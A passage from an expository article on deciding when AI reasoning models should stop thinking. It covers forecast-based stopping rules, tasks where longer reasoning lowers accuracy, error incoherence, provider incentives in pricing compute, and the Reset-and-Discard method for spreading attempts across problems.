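Suppose the rule subtracts 0.03 for every 512 tokens, and the forecast chance of success is 2% after another 512 tokens but 60% after another 4,096. A rule that considered only the next 512 tokens would stop, but this one continues because 0.60 is more than the 0.24 penalty for all 4,096. If the model already had an answer worth 0.9, the expected improvement would be only 0.06, and the rule would stop.

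To train the forecaster, the researchers cut finished chains of thought at regular intervals and had the model answer at each cut. On four sets of mathematics problems, the method let a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reach the same accuracy with 26% less compute than fixed cutoffs. It also needed 21% less compute than DeepConf, a method that stops when the model's confidence in its recent tokens falls too low. At the same length, it was up to 4.2 percentage points more accurate than fixed cutoffs.

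Zabounidis and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose between continuing an old chain and starting a new one. With the largest budgets, accuracy was an average of 9.9 percentage points higher than with the best version of DeepConf. When they let the system choose among three sizes of model, it was 1.7 points more accurate than the largest model alone.

The forecaster sometimes overestimates the chance of success, so the system continues when it should stop. This is a particular risk when the model lacks a concept it needs, because its reasoning on a problem it cannot solve may look much like its reasoning on a difficult one it can. The experiments limited thinking to 8,192 tokens and used models with at most eight billion weights, so they provide little evidence about a large model working on a research problem for hours.

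### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

So far, the main reason to stop has been to save compute, but longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to bring out this effect. In one, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, reads some irrelevant probabilities, and then has to calculate how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with longer reasoning. When the distraction was Python code, it fell to about 80%.

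Another task was to predict students' grades from data on their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the true grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which were plausible but weaker predictors, and became less accurate. Showing the model examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

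The researchers ran each task both with different requested amounts of reasoning and with the amount left to the model. In the second case, they drew five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. In the counting task with five distractions, DeepSeek's R1 got about 70% of its shortest answers right and 30% of its longest.

That figure doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the mistakes, since a model may write a long answer because it got confused early on. R1's accuracy didn't fall in the same way when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. The evidence that extra reasoning causes mistakes is stronger for Claude Opus 4, whose accuracy on this task fell in both setups. On logic puzzles, longer answers were also less accurate when models chose their own length, but the results were mixed when the researchers requested a length.

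Gema and colleagues found no such decline on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, and OpenAI's o3 improved on the Python version of the task when asked to reason longer. The harm therefore depends on the task and the model, and may also depend on training. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that longer reasoning made an untrained audio model much worse, but improved results after training that rewarded good reasoning steps. Accuracy peaked at 77.1% with reasoning chains of only 35 to 40 tokens.

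Longer reasoning can also make a model's mistakes less consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model's error can be split into bias, which repeats from one run to the next, as when the model always picks the same wrong option, and variance, which changes between runs. Variance's share of the total error is called incoherence.

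In tests with Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, incoherence rose with the length of reasoning. This was partly because models reason longer about hard questions, but the pattern also held among answers to the same question. On GPQA's science questions, answers longer than the median for their question were considerably more incoherent than shorter ones. On SWE-bench, the same was true of runs with more actions.

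The longer and shorter answers were nonetheless about equally accurate. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models larger reasoning budgets, performance improved, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. As with R1, an unusually long answer may be a sign that the model is having trouble.

Incoherence can help decide how to use the remaining budget. Averaging the probabilities from E separate answers divides the variance by about E and leaves the bias unchanged, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini. So if a model's answers to a question vary a lot, sampling a few more and taking a vote is more likely to help.

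### How models decide for themselves

In ordinary use, a reasoning model stops thinking when it generates a marker that ends its chain of thought. It won't necessarily do this when the expected gain from further reasoning no longer justifies the extra compute. Results for models that controlled their own reasoning length suggest that they often continue too long, although those models date from 2025.

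Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* that models already have the information they need to stop at the right time, but that ordinary sampling obscures it. They report that a different sampling method reveals it, and that training on the resulting shorter solutions improves both accuracy and efficiency on mathematics benchmarks. If they are right, much overthinking comes from the sampling method and could be removed without teaching the model anything new.

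*Settle* (2026) trains the model directly to decide when to stop. The method cuts a finished chain of thought at successively later points and asks the model for a short answer at each. It then trains the model to generate the end marker at points where its answer has stopped changing, and to continue at earlier points. The labels don't depend on whether the answer is right.

Under rational metareasoning, a model should stop when more thinking wouldn't change its answer, which should save compute. But a settled answer can be wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that when gpt-oss-20b gave false answers on SimpleQA, the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort. The model then often repeated it. Stopping earlier would save most of those later tokens but wouldn't correct the answer, so a system also needs some way to decide when to look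 the answer up or decline to give one.

The provider may also influence how long a commercial model thinks. GPT-5, for example, adjusts its depth of reasoning automatically. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers who charge for compute have a reason to use too much of it. In its example, a model is right 70% of the time at a cost to the provider of $0.25, or 90% of the time at a cost of $1. The user values each percentage point of accuracy at two cents, and the provider charges 25% more than its costs. The cheaper mode leaves the user $1.09 better off and earns the provider about six cents, while the expensive mode leaves the user $0.55 better off and earns the provider 25 cents.

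The provider will choose the expensive mode unless a competitor offers the user a better deal. In experiments with open models, Artola Velasco and colleagues found that charging for compute made the market up to 19% less efficient than it could be. They propose an auction in which providers bid on price and expected quality. A good stopping rule therefore has to be based on the user's costs and benefits, but the provider may have other priorities.

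### Dividing a budget among problems

When a model has many problems to solve with a fixed compute budget, it should compare each attempt with what the same compute could achieve on another problem. In the 97-failures example, the expected gain is 1.40 for the first attempt at a new problem and 1.39 for a second attempt after one failure. With an unlimited supply of similar new problems, the model should therefore never try the same one twice.

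Meir and colleagues turn this into a method called Reset-and-Discard. The model attempts every problem once, removes those it has solved, and repeats with the rest until the budget runs out. Meir and colleagues prove that when attempts are independent and the problems' difficulty is unknown, no other way of dividing the attempts solves more problems on average.

The paper compares Reset-and-Discard with working on each problem until it is solved, which can leave the model stuck indefinitely on an impossible problem. In the earlier benchmark with equal groups at p = 0.1, p = 0.001 and p = 0, a model that worked this way through the problems in random order would solve only two on average before getting stuck. If there are 300 problems, ten rounds of Reset-and-Discard solve about 66 of them in about 2,650 attempts.

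Reset-and-Discard reached the same coverage on SWE-bench Lite with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts, based on attempts that Brown and colleagues had recorded with a DeepSeek model. On GSM8K, a small Llama model solved 81% of the problems in the first round, compared with 34% when it used the same number of attempts to finish each problem before starting the next.

These savings look large partly because the comparison is with letting a model work on one problem forever, which few people would do. Limiting the model to ten attempts per problem, and stopping after a success, uses the same total number of attempts as ten rounds and solves just as many problems. But with rounds, nobody has to choose the limit in advance, and if the budget runs out early, the model has already solved most of the easy problems.

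Meir and colleagues prove that rounds remain the best policy with an imperfect checker, provided its rates of rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones add up to less than 100%. But the answers it accepts become less reliable as the easy problems disappear, which is another reason to stop even if compute remains. With b = 0.34 and a checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers, about a quarter of the answers accepted after 100 rounds would be right.

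If problems differ in value or in the compute they need, the model should next work on the one with the highest expected gain per unit of compute. A valuable problem may therefore get hundreds of attempts and a minor one only two or three. Meir and colleagues also suggest using a small, cheap model for the first rounds and sending only the problems it can't solve to a larger model or a higher reasoning setting.
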